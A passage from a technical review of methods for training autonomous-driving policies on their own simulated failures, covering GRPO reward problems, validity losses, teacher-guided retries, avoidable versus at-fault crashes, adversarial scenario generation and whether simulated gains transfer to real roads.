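Training makes the near miss more likely because its reward is above the group's average. The two collisions get the same advantage although one impact is much harder than the other. *Learning from Failures* (2026) describes the same weakness in other uses of GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, where every failed attempt receives the same penalty whatever its error.

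Now suppose the four plans start braking after 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 seconds. All four crash and score 0, so the mean is 0, every advantage is 0, and the policy learns nothing from the scene. This happens most often where the policy most needs to improve. If the policy brakes in time in 10% of its samples, a group of eight contains no success 43% of the time, and this rises to 92% if it brakes in time in only 1%. A group that does contain a success usually contains only one, and *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that the resulting updates are noisy.

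A common fix, which *EP-GRPO* (2026) attributes to the DAPO algorithm, is to detect such groups and sample again. This keeps the training batch informative but doesn't help with a scene in which the new samples also fail. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and a model's relative performance. This doesn't show that these groups hold training back, because a weaker model would fail more problems anyway.

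A reward with finer gradations solves only part of the problem. If the score fell with impact speed, the four late-braking plans would get different advantages, and the policy would learn to brake a little earlier, which is right in this case. But if the only way to avoid the crash were to steer round the car, ranking four late-braking plans would never reveal it. Dou (2026) makes this point in *FIRE-VLA* about groups in which every path is poor. The paper's method gives a frozen copy of the model the recorded human path and trains the model towards that copy's predictions. With this method, 11.2% of test examples had persistently poor paths, compared with 13.0% for plain GRPO. But of the 484 examples on which the starting model had failed persistently, the method fixed 122 and plain GRPO fixed 113, which is no clear difference. These figures measure distance from the human's path, not crashes.

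### Scoring every candidate

A planner that chooses from a fixed menu of paths doesn't depend on lucky samples. In the system of Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Learning on Failures*, a program generates candidate three-second paths along the route, and a network assigns each a probability. The researchers first trained the network by imitation. They then ran it in replayed recordings, collected the states from runs that ended in failure, and checked every candidate path in those states. A path is valid if it stays on the road, hits nothing, obeys the traffic rules, and is neither uncomfortable nor stuck. The loss is

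loss = −log( sum of the probabilities of all valid paths )

Suppose the network gives holding speed a probability of 0.85, braking 0.10 and changing lane 0.05, and only the last two are valid. The loss is −log 0.15 = 1.90. The update raises the network's scores for both valid paths, twice as strongly for braking as for the lane change because braking has twice the probability. This happens even if the policy would never have chosen either path. The method fails only if the menu contains no valid path.

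The researchers tested it in 220 short scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator with reactive traffic. The planner received exact information about its surroundings.

| Training | Scenarios completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Imitation | 48.7% |
| Validity loss on expert recordings only | 49.2% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 60.4% |
| Validity loss on failure states | 72.3% |
| Rule-based expert that supplied the recordings | 84.3% |

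The second row is the most informative because it shows that the new loss achieves almost nothing without the failure states. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less conclusive, because the researchers adapted an existing method to their own planner and a better adaptation might have narrowed the gap. Still, the adapted method learned more slowly than their own even with more training steps. They attribute this to the adapted method evaluating one action at a time, while the validity loss compares all candidates at once.

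An earlier approach leaves the original policy unchanged and adds a specialist for each kind of failure. *DeFIX* (Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues, 2022), from the group behind the cruise-control experiment, recreates a place where an imitation-trained policy failed and trains a separate policy there by reinforcement learning. A classifier chooses which policy drives at each moment. The group tested only one specialist, which overtakes vehicles stuck in the road. Adding it raised average route completion from 90% to 96% on short routes and from 75% to 90% on long ones. On its own, the specialist completed 5% of the long routes, so the result depends on switching at the right moment. The approach prevents forgetting, but every new kind of failure needs another policy and makes the classifier's task harder.

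### A nearby safe path

Most current planners generate paths freely, so there is no menu to check. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *RefineDrive*, look up a better path instead. They start with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes in camera images and text and outputs a path, and run it on the training scenes of the NAVSIM benchmark. For every plan that causes a collision or leaves the drivable area, they build a training example in three steps:

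1. A program reads the diagnosis from the simulator's records. For a collision, it notes the time, the type of object and where the object appears in the camera image. For a road departure, it notes the time and the side.
2. A search goes through a bank of human paths from other scenes, starting with those most similar to the failed one. It simulates each in the current scene and stops at the first that avoids collisions, stays on the road and keeps an adequate time-to-collision.
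3. The model receives the scene and its failed path, and learns to output the diagnosis followed by the safe path.

In the braking car example, the failed plan brakes after 1.0 seconds, and the search would probably return a plan that brakes slightly earlier rather than one that changes lanes. This narrows credit assignment because most of the plan stays the same and the error is in the part that changed. At test time, the model receives only the scene and produces a plan directly.

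The experiments give some support for keeping the change small. Training on the nearest safe paths raised the PDM Score from 87.7 to 88.6. Training on the human driver's paths in the same scenes raised it only to 88.2, although the human paths themselves scored slightly higher on average. Leaving out the diagnosis gave a score of 88.3.

The model then trains with GRPO and a reward that ranks any safe path above any unsafe one. A safe path gets between 2 and 2.75 points, depending on its safety margin and progress. An unsafe path gets between 0 and 1, with more points if the violation is smaller or comes later. Four paths that all crash therefore get different rewards, so the policy can still learn from them.

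| Training | PDMS | No at-fault collision | Stays on the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.7 | 98.6 | 95.8 | 81.1 |
| Corrections only | 88.6 | 98.7 | 96.4 | 82.0 |
| Corrections, then GRPO on the PDM Score | 91.1 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 87.2 |
| GRPO with the new reward, no corrections | 91.2 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 88.8 |
| Corrections, then GRPO with the new reward | 91.7 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 87.2 |

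Without the corrections, the PDM Score drops by only half a point, but the collision score falls from 98.7 to 97.8, which is 2.2 points below the maximum instead of 1.3. Reinforcement learning made the model drive further in the same time, and the corrections appear to have kept this from causing more collisions. The final model is no better than the starting model at avoiding collisions, within rounding. Its PDM Score is higher because it is better at staying on the road and makes more progress. These are single values without error bars, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

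### A second attempt with a teacher's help

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures*, keep GRPO and try to add a successful plan to every group that lacks one. Their method, ELF-VLA, samples a group of eight plans per scene. For each plan with a PDM Score below 0.8, a larger teacher model receives the scene, the failed plan, the simulator's scores and the path the human drove. It writes a report on what went wrong in the choice of manoeuvre, the written reasoning and the planned path, with advice such as a target speed. The driving model then tries again with the report in its prompt. If a second attempt scores higher than all eight original plans, ELF-VLA adds it to the group.

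Suppose all eight original plans score 0 and the second attempt scores 0.9. The group's mean is now 0.1, the second attempt has an advantage of +2.83, and each of the others has −0.35, so GRPO can learn from the scene again. Because the formula divides by the standard deviation, the advantages would be the same if the second attempt had scored only 0.1, so a barely adequate correction is reinforced as strongly as an excellent one. In the experiments, the reward also included points for correct formatting and for ending near the human's endpoint, so groups of failures still provided some signal.

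The driving model had the teacher's report when it produced the second attempt, but it has to learn to produce the same answer without the report. At first it may assign that answer a very low probability, so the researchers changed the update to give unlikely words more influence. Without this change, the score fell from 91.0 to 89.3.

| Training | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 87.4 |
| GRPO | 89.0 |
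| GRPO with the human path added to the group | 89.2 |
| GRPO with second attempts after simple rule-based feedback | 89.6 |
| GRPO with second attempts after the teacher's report | 91.0 |

Adding the human path directly helped little, which the researchers attribute to how much it differs from anything the model would produce itself. During training, every plan scored below 0.8 in 1.08% of scenes, compared with 2.73% with plain GRPO.

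The improvement is sensitive to the settings. The 91.0 came from training on 24,000 scenes that the researchers chose because the model failed in them or was inconsistent. With a random 24,000 scenes the score was 88.9, and with all 85,000 it was 89.1, about the same as plain GRPO. Adding four second attempts to each group instead of one also lowered the score, to 89.0. The teacher's reports thus seem to help mainly when the scenes are carefully chosen. If the researchers chose these settings by their scores on the test scenes, 91.0 also somewhat overstates the model's performance.

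*SafeAlign-VLA* (2026) includes both safe and unsafe reference paths in the comparison. It reports a score of 89.1, an improvement of 1.3% over the same model trained without the unsafe examples.

### Going back to before the mistake

By the moment of failure, it may be too late to plan a better path. *CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to an earlier point in the run and lets the policy drive on from there in a different style. The method starts with a policy that learned by self-play and takes its driving style as an input.

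The program uses the critic's predictions from the failed run to find the point of return. It sets a threshold halfway between the highest prediction in a window before the failure and the prediction at the failure itself, then goes back to the last saved state whose prediction is at or above the threshold. Suppose the critic predicts 8 points at the start of the braking car run, 6 after half a second, 3 after one second and 0 at the crash. The threshold is 4, so the program returns to the half-second mark, when braking would still have been in time.

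From that state, the program replays the original style and five alternatives, from cautious to aggressive. The other cars react to the ego. A retry succeeds only if the ego reaches its goal in time without colliding or leaving the road. It also fails if any other vehicle crashes or leaves the road, unless that vehicle did so at the same time or earlier in the replay of the original style. The program repeats the best retry with new random numbers and discards it if the repeat fails. The policy then learns to reproduce the successful driving while set to its normal style. About 41% of the searches found an acceptable retry, and 88% of those passed the repeat.

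The researchers tested the resulting policy on 1,000 highly interactive traffic situations, each with eight kinds of traffic. They compared it with "Aggressive style throughout", a policy that learned to imitate the aggressive style everywhere, without any search.

| Policy | Score | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.5 | 3.75% |
| Continued self-play | 58.7 | 2.17% |
| Aggressive style throughout | 65.4 | 4.46% |
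| CounterPlay | 66.6 | 2.57% |

Each of the three retrained policies used 1% of the original training budget. Retrying only in the original style gave a score of 59.8, so changing style accounts for most of the gain. The starting point matters less. Going back a fixed 3 seconds gave 65.2, and going back a fixed 1 second gave 62.8.

CounterPlay mainly corrects hesitation. The starting policy ran out of time in 23% of runs and caused a collision in about 4%. CounterPlay completed 46% of the timed-out runs, compared with 5% for continued self-play. A run scores zero whether the car waits too long or crashes, so the score heavily rewards completing timed-out runs. For a developer who cares mainly about crashes, continued self-play did at least as well in the normal driving style. However, CounterPlay achieved most of the benefit of aggressive driving with far fewer collisions.

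### Which check accepts the correction

In all four methods, one component proposes a correction and an automated check accepts or rejects it.

| Method | Source of the correction | Condition for accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity Learning | fixed menu of paths | passes rule checks for 3 seconds in recorded traffic |
| RefineDrive | human path from another scene | passes NAVSIM's safety checks for 4 seconds |
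| ELF-VLA | second attempt after a teacher's report | higher PDM Score than every first attempt |
| CounterPlay | retry in another driving style | reaches the goal twice in reactive traffic without new harm to others |

DeFIX has a weaker arrangement because its hand-written reward function both trains the specialist and labels the moments when the classifier should hand over control. An error in that function therefore affects the specialist and the labels.

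A mistake by the source does limited damage if the check is good. When ELF-VLA's teacher gives bad advice, the second attempt usually scores poorly and never enters the group. But the score doesn't test the explanation. One of the paper's sample reports discusses the car's position at 8 seconds, although a NAVSIM plan lasts only 4 seconds. The driving model writes out its reasoning before the path, so it can learn a faulty explanation along with a path that happens to score well. RefineDrive avoids this by taking the diagnosis from the simulator's records. In CounterPlay, a poor prediction by the critic sends the search to an unhelpful state and wastes computing time, but it can't make a failed retry count as a success.

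A mistake in the check goes into the training data. Suppose the ego approaches a slow van while another car follows closely, and the nearest path scored as safe brakes to a standstill. The replayed car behind may then hit the ego, but NAVSIM doesn't count that as an at-fault collision, so RefineDrive would accept the path and use it as a correct example in training. The error would not show up in its test scores either, because the same simulator is used to find failures, accept corrections, supply the reward and compute the final result. ELF-VLA has the same weakness, and Luo and colleagues name the non-reactive simulator as a limitation.

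A bad correction can also go undetected within the time limit. Arasteh and colleagues give the example of a path that is valid for three seconds but leaves the vehicle trapped beside a construction site. They used recorded traffic to decide which paths to accept but tested the planner in reactive traffic, which is a stronger test than using the same simulator for both. At first, results in recorded traffic did not reliably predict those in reactive traffic. Agreement improved after they cut the recordings into 12-second pieces, which gave the ego vehicle less time to drift from the recorded situation.

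CounterPlay lets other cars react during training, but most of them are copies of the policy itself. An assertive merge may succeed only because those copies give way. The tests suggest that this doesn't explain all of the policy's improvement, since its gain over continued self-play was largest (10 points) in replayed traffic, which never gives way. The check for harm covers collisions and road departures but not near misses or emergency braking by other vehicles. Wei and colleagues have not measured how the finished policy affects those vehicles.

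Weakening the check by accepting retries without the repeat run lowered the score only from 66.6 to 66.2, but at-fault collisions rose from 2.6% to 3.1%. The evidence is weak because the collision rate varies by about 0.3 points between training runs. Still, a developer who looked only at the score would have seen almost no reason to keep the repeat run.

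## Failures the policy could have avoided and failures it could not

In some simulated crashes, there is no better plan to find, and a policy that trains on them learns nothing or, worse, learns to stop driving. The third premise is that the policy could have avoided the failures it trains on, so training requires a test that separates avoidable crashes from unavoidable ones. This test is hard to design because whether a crash was avoidable depends on how early the policy could have acted and what it could have known.

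### Avoidability and fault

An avoidable failure is one that some feasible driving behaviour would have prevented in the same scenario. In the braking car example, both cars travel at 20 m/s, the lead car stops within 25 m, and the ego needs 33.3 m once it brakes. If the ego starts to brake r seconds after the lead car, it avoids contact only if the gap is larger than

20r + 33.3 − 25 = 20r + 8.3 metres

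With its one-second delay, the policy needs 28.3 m to avoid a collision by braking, while a car that reacts instantly needs 8.3 m. The policy could therefore have avoided a collision from 25 m by reacting faster, but even an instant reaction would not let a car avoid one from 8 m by braking. Between those distances, whether a collision is avoidable depends on how fast a car can be expected to react. If the practical minimum is half a second, braking can prevent collisions from 18.3 m or more.

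Fault is a separate matter. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, holds a driver responsible for a collision if the driver failed to respond properly once the situation became dangerous. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, give the minimum safe distance to a car ahead as

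d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v₂² / (2b_max)

where v₁ is the speed of the car behind, v₂ the speed of the car in front, ρ the response time and a the strongest acceleration allowed during that time. The car behind must brake at b_min or harder, and b_max is the hardest braking possible for the car in front.

With ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 0 and the braking values of the example, the safe distance d is 18.3 m at the start, so a gap of 25 m is safe. As the lead car slows, the gap shrinks and d grows, and after 0.33 seconds the gap is smaller than d. The ego then has half a second to respond, until 0.83 seconds, which is also the last moment when braking can prevent the collision. An ego that waits a full second is at fault.

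The table shows how avoidability and fault can come apart. It judges avoidability from the moment the first car brakes.

| | Ego at fault | Ego not at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | The ego waits a second before braking from a 25 m gap | The ego brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it |
| Unavoidable | The ego has chosen to follow at 8 m when the lead car brakes | Another car cuts in 8 m ahead and brakes at once |

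The ego vehicle following at 8 m could have dropped back ten seconds earlier, so the same crash would count as avoidable in a simulation that started earlier.

Testers need a rule that a program can use to separate avoidable from unavoidable crashes across thousands of cases. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) generated collisions with language models. They call a collision avoidable if, at any instant in the last two seconds before it, the ego vehicle had 5 m of free space to the side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m of clear road ahead, where v is its speed. By this rule about 60% of the collisions were avoidable, but the share was 40% under one method of setting the ego vehicle's speed and 80% under the other. The researchers describe the rule as a heuristic and its result as weak evidence of a correctable fault.

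The rule would give the wrong result for the braking car because it leaves out the distance the lead car still travels before it stops. At 20 m/s the rule requires 32.3 m of clear road, more than the 25 m gap, so the collision would be classified as unavoidable unless there is room at the side.

*SaFeR* (2026) uses a more rigorous concept, the largest feasible region, which contains every state from which the ego could still avoid a collision. With an initial gap of 25 m, the ego leaves this region 0.83 seconds after the lead car brakes. Nobody can work out the region's boundary by hand in busy traffic, so SaFeR uses a neural network to estimate it from recorded driving.

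### Why a search drifts towards hopeless crashes

A reward for collisions does not favour avoidable ones. Unavoidable collisions are also easier to find, because they happen whatever the policy does, while avoidable ones depend on a weakness in the particular policy being tested. As training removes avoidable collisions, the unavoidable share grows. For example, if a policy has 8 avoidable and 2 unavoidable collisions per million runs, and retraining removes 7 of the avoidable ones, the unavoidable share rises from 20% to 67%. This may be why Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only 5 of their strong policy's 187 collisions to be avoidable.

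Adaptive stress testing penalises improbable events, but it can still return failures that the policy could not have avoided. Corso and colleagues ran it on two cars approaching a crosswalk with two pedestrians, and counted a run as a failure if a car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or of the other car. In all 25 failures that the search returned, the first car stopped well before the crosswalk and a pedestrian then walked up to it. This takes only mild changes in walking speed and direction, so the search scores it as fairly probable.

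The researchers tried two changes to the reward. The first uses RSS to label each time step of the car's behaviour as proper or improper, and counts a collision as a failure only if the improper share exceeds a set value. In a simpler scenario with one car and one pedestrian, most collisions from the original search were not the car's fault. Typically, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, every collision included some improper behaviour, and in most of them it took up more than a quarter of the run. In one, the car failed to stop for a pedestrian in front of it because of sensor errors, a fault that engineers can fix.

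The new reward is supposed to steer the search towards improper behaviour in runs without an at-fault collision. The formula in the paper subtracts the improper share, which would steer the search away from improper behaviour, so the sign is probably a misprint.

The second change rewards failures whose paths differ from those already found. In the scenario with two pedestrians, this produced 4 failures in which the first car braked too little and 6 in which the second car followed too closely. The pedestrians still caused the other 15. Rewarding variety helps the search find more than the most common type of crash, but it doesn't ensure that the policy could have avoided the failures. Corso and colleagues left combining the two rewards to future work.

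A search for at-fault crashes can find more serious crashes as well as mild ones. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports generating collisions at all three of its levels of braking demand while keeping the driving within its limits for physical plausibility.

### What an unsolvable scenario teaches

If every action ends in a crash with the same penalty, the policy learns nothing on average, just as it learned nothing from the four braking plans that all scored 0. *From Attacks to Curricula* gives this as the first drawback of attacks that only maximise collisions.

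The argument depends on the fixed penalty. If the ego vehicle is 8 m behind the lead car and brakes at the same instant, it hits the lead car at 2 m/s. If it brakes a second later, it hits at 8.9 m/s, with about 20 times the energy. A pass-or-fail reward treats these two failures the same, but a loss that rises with impact speed would teach the policy to brake at once. Developers who care about severity should therefore be slower to discard unavoidable crashes than developers who only count crashes.

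Overcaution is a worse problem. Suppose crossing a junction earns 1 point, a crash loses 10 and waiting earns nothing. If an adversary rams the ego vehicle in a share q of crossings, whatever the ego does, then a crossing earns (1 − q) − 10q = 1 − 11q points on average. Once q exceeds 1 in 11, the best policy is never to cross. The policy learns from its training traffic, even though q may be one in a million in real traffic.

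A policy that keeps the car parked prevents the crash, even when no other behaviour would. If that counted as avoiding the failure, almost every crash would be avoidable, so a useful definition of "avoidable" must also include reasonable progress.

### Limiting the attacker

Adaptive stress testing penalises improbable attacks, and CAT does the same by weighting each attack by its probability. This is not enough to rule out unavoidable failures, because a probable attack can still be unavoidable, as with the pedestrians who walk up to a stopped car.

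Another option is to limit the number of attacks. In *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy called CARRL to turn left across simulated traffic while an adversary falsified its observations. The observations are 26 numbers, such as the distances and speeds of nearby cars, and the adversary can alter them in at most 5 of up to 30 time steps. The adversary chooses a target acceleration for the ego, and a program then uses the policy's own network to find the small change in the observations that brings the ego's acceleration closest to that target.

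Many earlier methods treated the adversary's gain as the policy's loss, so the adversary also earned rewards for attacks that only slowed the ego vehicle down. In CARRL, the adversary scores only for crashes, while the policy gains points for speed and loses a point for a crash. Because attacked steps are rare, Wei and colleagues store them separately and draw half of each training batch from them. They also limit how much a false observation can change the policy's choice of action.

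| Largest change to an observation | Collisions, CARRL | Collisions, safety-constrained baseline | Collisions, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 3.7% | 31.8% | 82.2% |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 50.5% | 87.3% |
| 0.07 | 38.7% | 61.3% | 90.0% |

CARRL is clearly more robust to these attacks, though it still crashes in more than a third of runs under the strongest. It also drives more slowly. Without any attack, it averages 10.98 m/s to PPO's 12.97, and both complete every turn. Wei and colleagues consider the 15% loss of speed a sensible trade for safety, but that depends on how often such errors occur on the road. The budget limits the number of attacks but not how unlikely they can be, and dirt on a sensor isn't targeted to cause the error that most harms this particular network. The tests covered deliberate attacks, not ordinary sensor noise, so they don't show whether the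 slower driving would prevent real crashes.

Rationing the attacks did help compared with attacking constantly. A version of the policy trained with an attack at every step crashed more often even in undisturbed traffic. Wei and colleagues describe its driving as too aggressive, which suggests that too much adversarial training can make a policy reckless as well as timid. They attribute the aggressive driving to a lack of normal driving in the training data.

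### Requiring that another driver can cope

A more direct remedy is to have another driver attempt the same scenario. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*, train two policies together, a teacher and a student. The teacher first controls some of the cars and tries to make the student's cars crash. It then controls all the cars and has to get through without a collision. Its reward is

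student's crashes − teacher's crashes + realism

where the realism term is higher the closer the driving stays to recorded human driving. If the student crashes and the teacher doesn't, the teacher gains 1 point. If both crash, the points cancel, so an unsolvable scenario earns nothing. As the student improves, old attacks stop paying and the teacher has to find new ones.

The teacher could cheat by attacking the student's cars harder than its own. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues replay the same attack in both runs. They also split the teacher into an attacker and a demonstrator. The demonstrator has the same network design as the student and is not told whom the attacker is targeting.

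The researchers trained on recorded highway traffic and tested on more than 100 hand-designed dangerous scenarios, such as sudden cut-ins and hard braking. The student collided in 8.2% of them, compared with 12.7% for an adversarial method without a teacher and 40.4% for imitation. In ordinary highway traffic, the student had no collisions, while the adversarial method had a collision rate of 1.4% and imitation had a rate of 1.9%. The researchers also left out parts of the teacher's reward to see what each part contributes.

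| Teacher's reward, besides the student's crashes | Collisions, dangerous scenarios | Collisions, ordinary highway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 16.4% | 2.5% |
| Solvability | 18.6% | 2.3% |
| Realism | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Solvability and realism | 8.8% | 0% |

Without the solvability term, the student became overcautious and made extreme evasive manoeuvres in normal traffic, but it had only a quarter as many collisions in dangerous scenarios as the student trained with both terms. A developer who tested only on dangerous scenarios would conclude that the solvability term does harm. If the collision percentages for normal and dangerous scenarios are comparable, the student trained with both terms has fewer collisions overall as long as dangerous scenarios make up less than about 21% of driving, and on real roads they make up far less.

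The case for the fair-play rules is weaker. Without either rule, the student collided in 1.3% of the dangerous scenarios and 0.3% of the ordinary ones, and some developers might accept that tradeoff.

Training on solvable scenarios doesn't rule out overcaution either. Zhang and colleagues used the trained teacher to generate data for two other driving systems that perceive the road through a simulated laser scanner. The first detects individual objects. Its collision rate in the dangerous scenarios fell from 58% to zero, and it still drove almost as far on the ordinary highway as before. The second estimates which areas of the road are occupied. Its collision rate fell from 52% to zero, but it covered 35% less distance on the ordinary highway. It became just as slow when the researchers trained it directly on the dangerous test scenarios, so its limited perception may force it to drive slowly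 in scenarios that another system could solve at normal speed.

### Choosing what the policy can learn next

*From Attacks to Curricula* adds a prediction of what the policy can currently handle. Its method, AlignADV, generates 32 candidate paths for another car in the same way as CAT. A rule-based expert then drives the ego car against each path. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route, so the expert can't succeed by parking.

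The researchers use these verdicts to adjust the network by direct preference optimisation. Each training example pairs a preferred path, which is solvable, with a rejected one, which is not, and the update makes the preferred path more likely relative to a frozen copy of the network. If all 32 paths are unsolvable, the preferred paths are those in which the expert gets further before it fails.

This reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20. The paths stayed about as varied and about as dangerous, with an average minimum time-to-collision of 0.58 seconds before and after. But the 606 were only 4% of all paths, though their share among the attacks used in training may have been higher, since the method picks paths likely to hit the ego vehicle.

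A second network predicts whether the current policy will succeed in a given scenario. Its inputs include a "behavioural fingerprint", which is the policy's actions in 149 fixed situations. Its predictions are right 73% of the time. In the tenth of cases where it rates failure most likely, the policy fails 88.5% of the time. Every 25,000 steps, the method updates the predictions and sets each scenario's weight to 1 minus the policy's predicted chance of success.

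All policies trained on 382 recorded traffic scenes and took their tests in 98 others.

| Training scenarios | Selection | Crashes, normal traffic | Crashes, adversarial traffic | Steps to get below 16% in normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | random | 18.7 ± 2.7% | 40.3 ± 1.5% | not reached |
| CAT | random | 16.0 ± 1.3% | 35.8 ± 2.0% | 950,000 |
| Solvable attacks | random | 14.8 ± 2.6% | 33.3 ± 1.3% | 693,000 |
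| Solvable attacks | by past results | 14.9 ± 1.1% | 35.0 ± 1.9% | 913,000 |
| Solvable attacks | by predicted success | 11.8 ± 1.8% | 31.4 ± 3.5% | 564,000 |

Compared with CAT, the full method cut the crash rate in normal traffic by 26% and reached the 16% threshold with 59% of the training steps. It also completed more of the route, 79% versus 76%, so the policy didn't get safer by staying still. In adversarial traffic, it cut crashes by 12% in relative terms.

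In normal traffic, solvability accounts for the smaller part of the drop in crashes. Replacing CAT's attacks with solvable ones lowered the crash rate by 1.2 points, about one scene out of 98 and well within the spread between training runs. Selection by predicted success lowered it by another 3 points. In adversarial traffic, solvability contributed slightly more than selection, 2.5 points against 1.9. Solvability also accounts for about two thirds of the reduction in training steps, but that reduction is uncertain because CAT's final crash rate, 15.95%, barely crossed the threshold at the end of training. A slightly higher threshold might have given a very different ratio. The 564,000 steps also exclude those spent training the earlier policies whose runs trained the predictor, and the two expert policies whose value estimates it uses.

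The selection rule only roughly targets scenarios at the edge of the policy's ability. A scenario with a 2% chance of success gets about twice the weight of one with a 50% chance, even though the policy will rarely succeed in it. A weight of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success, would peak at 50% and fall to almost nothing at 2%. The paper's rule makes sense only if nearly all scenarios are solvable, so it relies on the expert's verdicts.

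Even the best policy crashed in about one of every eight nine-second scenes of normal traffic and in nearly a third of the adversarial scenes. As with CAT, gains for a policy this weak may not carry over to one that rarely fails.

### Real dangers that a filter can remove

A filter that keeps only solvable scenarios may discard real dangers that are hard to avoid. Suppose a pedestrian steps out between parked cars 12 m ahead of an ego travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h). With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the ego needs 7 + 16.3 = 23.3 m to stop, so braking can't prevent the collision. At 8 m/s it would have needed only 9.3 m. But slowing gently from 14 to 8 m/s, at 2 m/s², takes three seconds, so the ego would have to begin before the pedestrian appears. Slowing down beside parked cars may be the most valuable lesson in this scenario, but a filter that judges solvability from the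 moment the pedestrian comes into view would remove the scenario from training.

This objection applies to the RSS reward of Corso and colleagues. Under their rules, a car behaves improperly only if it fails to respond to an imminent collision. If the ego vehicle passes the parked cars at 14 m/s, brakes as hard as required and still crashes, it has behaved properly, so the search wouldn't report the crash.

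Ghazal and colleagues' rule would keep this collision, though for a poor reason. When the two-second window opens, the ego is 27 m away and needs less than 17 m to stop. But the pedestrian does not appear until 0.9 seconds before the collision, so only a driver who knew the future would have braked when the window opened.

The expert in *From Attacks to Curricula* does receive the true future positions of all other vehicles. If its look-ahead is long enough, it can slow down in time, and the filter keeps hazards of this kind. But the expert responds to a threat only by braking or, if a car approaches fast from behind, by accelerating. It steers only to follow its lane, so the filter rejects any crash that the ego could prevent only by swerving. The 85% rule may also reject scenarios in which the right response is to stop and stay stopped for the rest of the nine seconds.

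Zhang and colleagues come closest to a fair test because their demonstrator has the same information as the student. But both see the positions of all nearby cars, so their training simulator has no hazards that emerge unseen from behind other vehicles.

The objection therefore applies most strongly to fault-based filters and short time windows. Starting each run several seconds before the hazard removes much of the problem, because slowing early then counts as a way to avoid the failure. Developers can also keep the rejected scenarios and train on them with a loss that depends on impact speed.

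Scenarios rejected from training still have to count toward the failure probability. In the earlier example, retraining reduced avoidable crashes from 8 to 1 per million runs and left 2 unavoidable ones. A developer who also filtered the test scenarios would report that the risk fell eightfold, to 1 crash per million runs, when the total risk fell from 10 to 3.

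## Whether lower simulated risk carries over to the road

A fall from 10 crashes to 3 per million simulated runs matters only if crashes on real roads fall too. The fourth premise is that they do, even after the policy has been trained to lower the simulated figure. Let p_sim be a policy's failure probability in the simulator and p_road its failure probability in the real traffic that the simulator imitates. A training gain transfers if p_road falls when p_sim falls. If retraining cuts p_sim by 75% and p_road by 50%, two thirds of the gain has transferred.

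### Four gaps between the simulator and the road

Lower simulated risk can carry over to the road even if the simulator is inaccurate, because an error that affects the old and new policies equally doesn't change the comparison between them. In the earlier example, the ego's brakes deliver 6 m/s² in the simulator and 5 m/s² on the road. The table shows the starting gap the ego needs to avoid contact.

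| Policy | In the simulator | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes after 1 second | 28.3 m | 35 m |
| Brakes after half a second | 18.3 m | 25 m |

The simulator's results are too optimistic by 6.7 m for both policies, so the faster reaction makes the same 10 m difference in the simulator and on the road. The simulated and real differences stop matching when training also changes something that depends on the error, such as how closely the ego vehicle follows.

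Vehicle dynamics, including braking, are one of four differences between simulation and the road that can stop lower simulated risk from carrying over. The kinematic bicycle model leaves out tyre grip, so a policy can learn swerves that a real car could not complete on a wet road. The next section describes gains that reversed when researchers changed the simulator's vehicle controller.

Lower simulated risk may also fail to carry over to the road if simulated sensor images differ from real ones. For example, if the renderer draws brake lights more sharply than a real camera records them in rain, a policy may react within half a second in simulation but take a full second on the road.

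Simulated road users may also behave differently from people. If simulated drivers always make room for a merging car, the policy learns to merge into gaps that a real driver would close.

Finally, the simulator may generate scenarios at the wrong frequencies. As an earlier example showed, this can make a more dangerous policy look safer. In the extreme case, a hazard never occurs in the simulator.

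### World Engine: from recorded failures to a retrained policy

In *World Engine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) took a policy from Huawei's production system through the whole process, from finding its failures to driving it on public roads. They also applied the method to a small research model, which they trained on nuPlan, a public dataset of recorded driving, and tested only in simulation. The research version has four steps.

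1. **Find failures in the recordings.** The team trained a planner by imitation on about 50,000 scenes. It takes in images from eight cameras and picks a path from a fixed list. They then ran it on the same scenes in a simple simulator with replayed traffic, and kept the 5,340 scenes in which its plan hit something or left the road. That is about one scene in ten.

2. **Rebuild the scenes.** A technique called 3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a cloud of small, coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids, and adjusts them until the rendered images match the recorded ones. Each moving vehicle has its own cloud, separate from the road and buildings. The simulator can therefore move a car, remove it, or show the scene from a position where the recording vehicle never was.

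3. **Vary the traffic.** A diffusion model, which turns random noise into paths step by step, generates new movements for the other road users. In one mode, it keeps the original interaction but shifts the destination of every vehicle near the ego by up to a metre. In the other, it picks one of the ego's nearest neighbours, for instance one of the closest three, and gives it a destination within a metre or two of the ego's own, which often produces a cut-in.

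4. **Retrain by reinforcement learning.** The policy drives in these scenes and learns from a mixture of simulated runs and ordinary recordings, with extra weight on moments of failure or near-failure.

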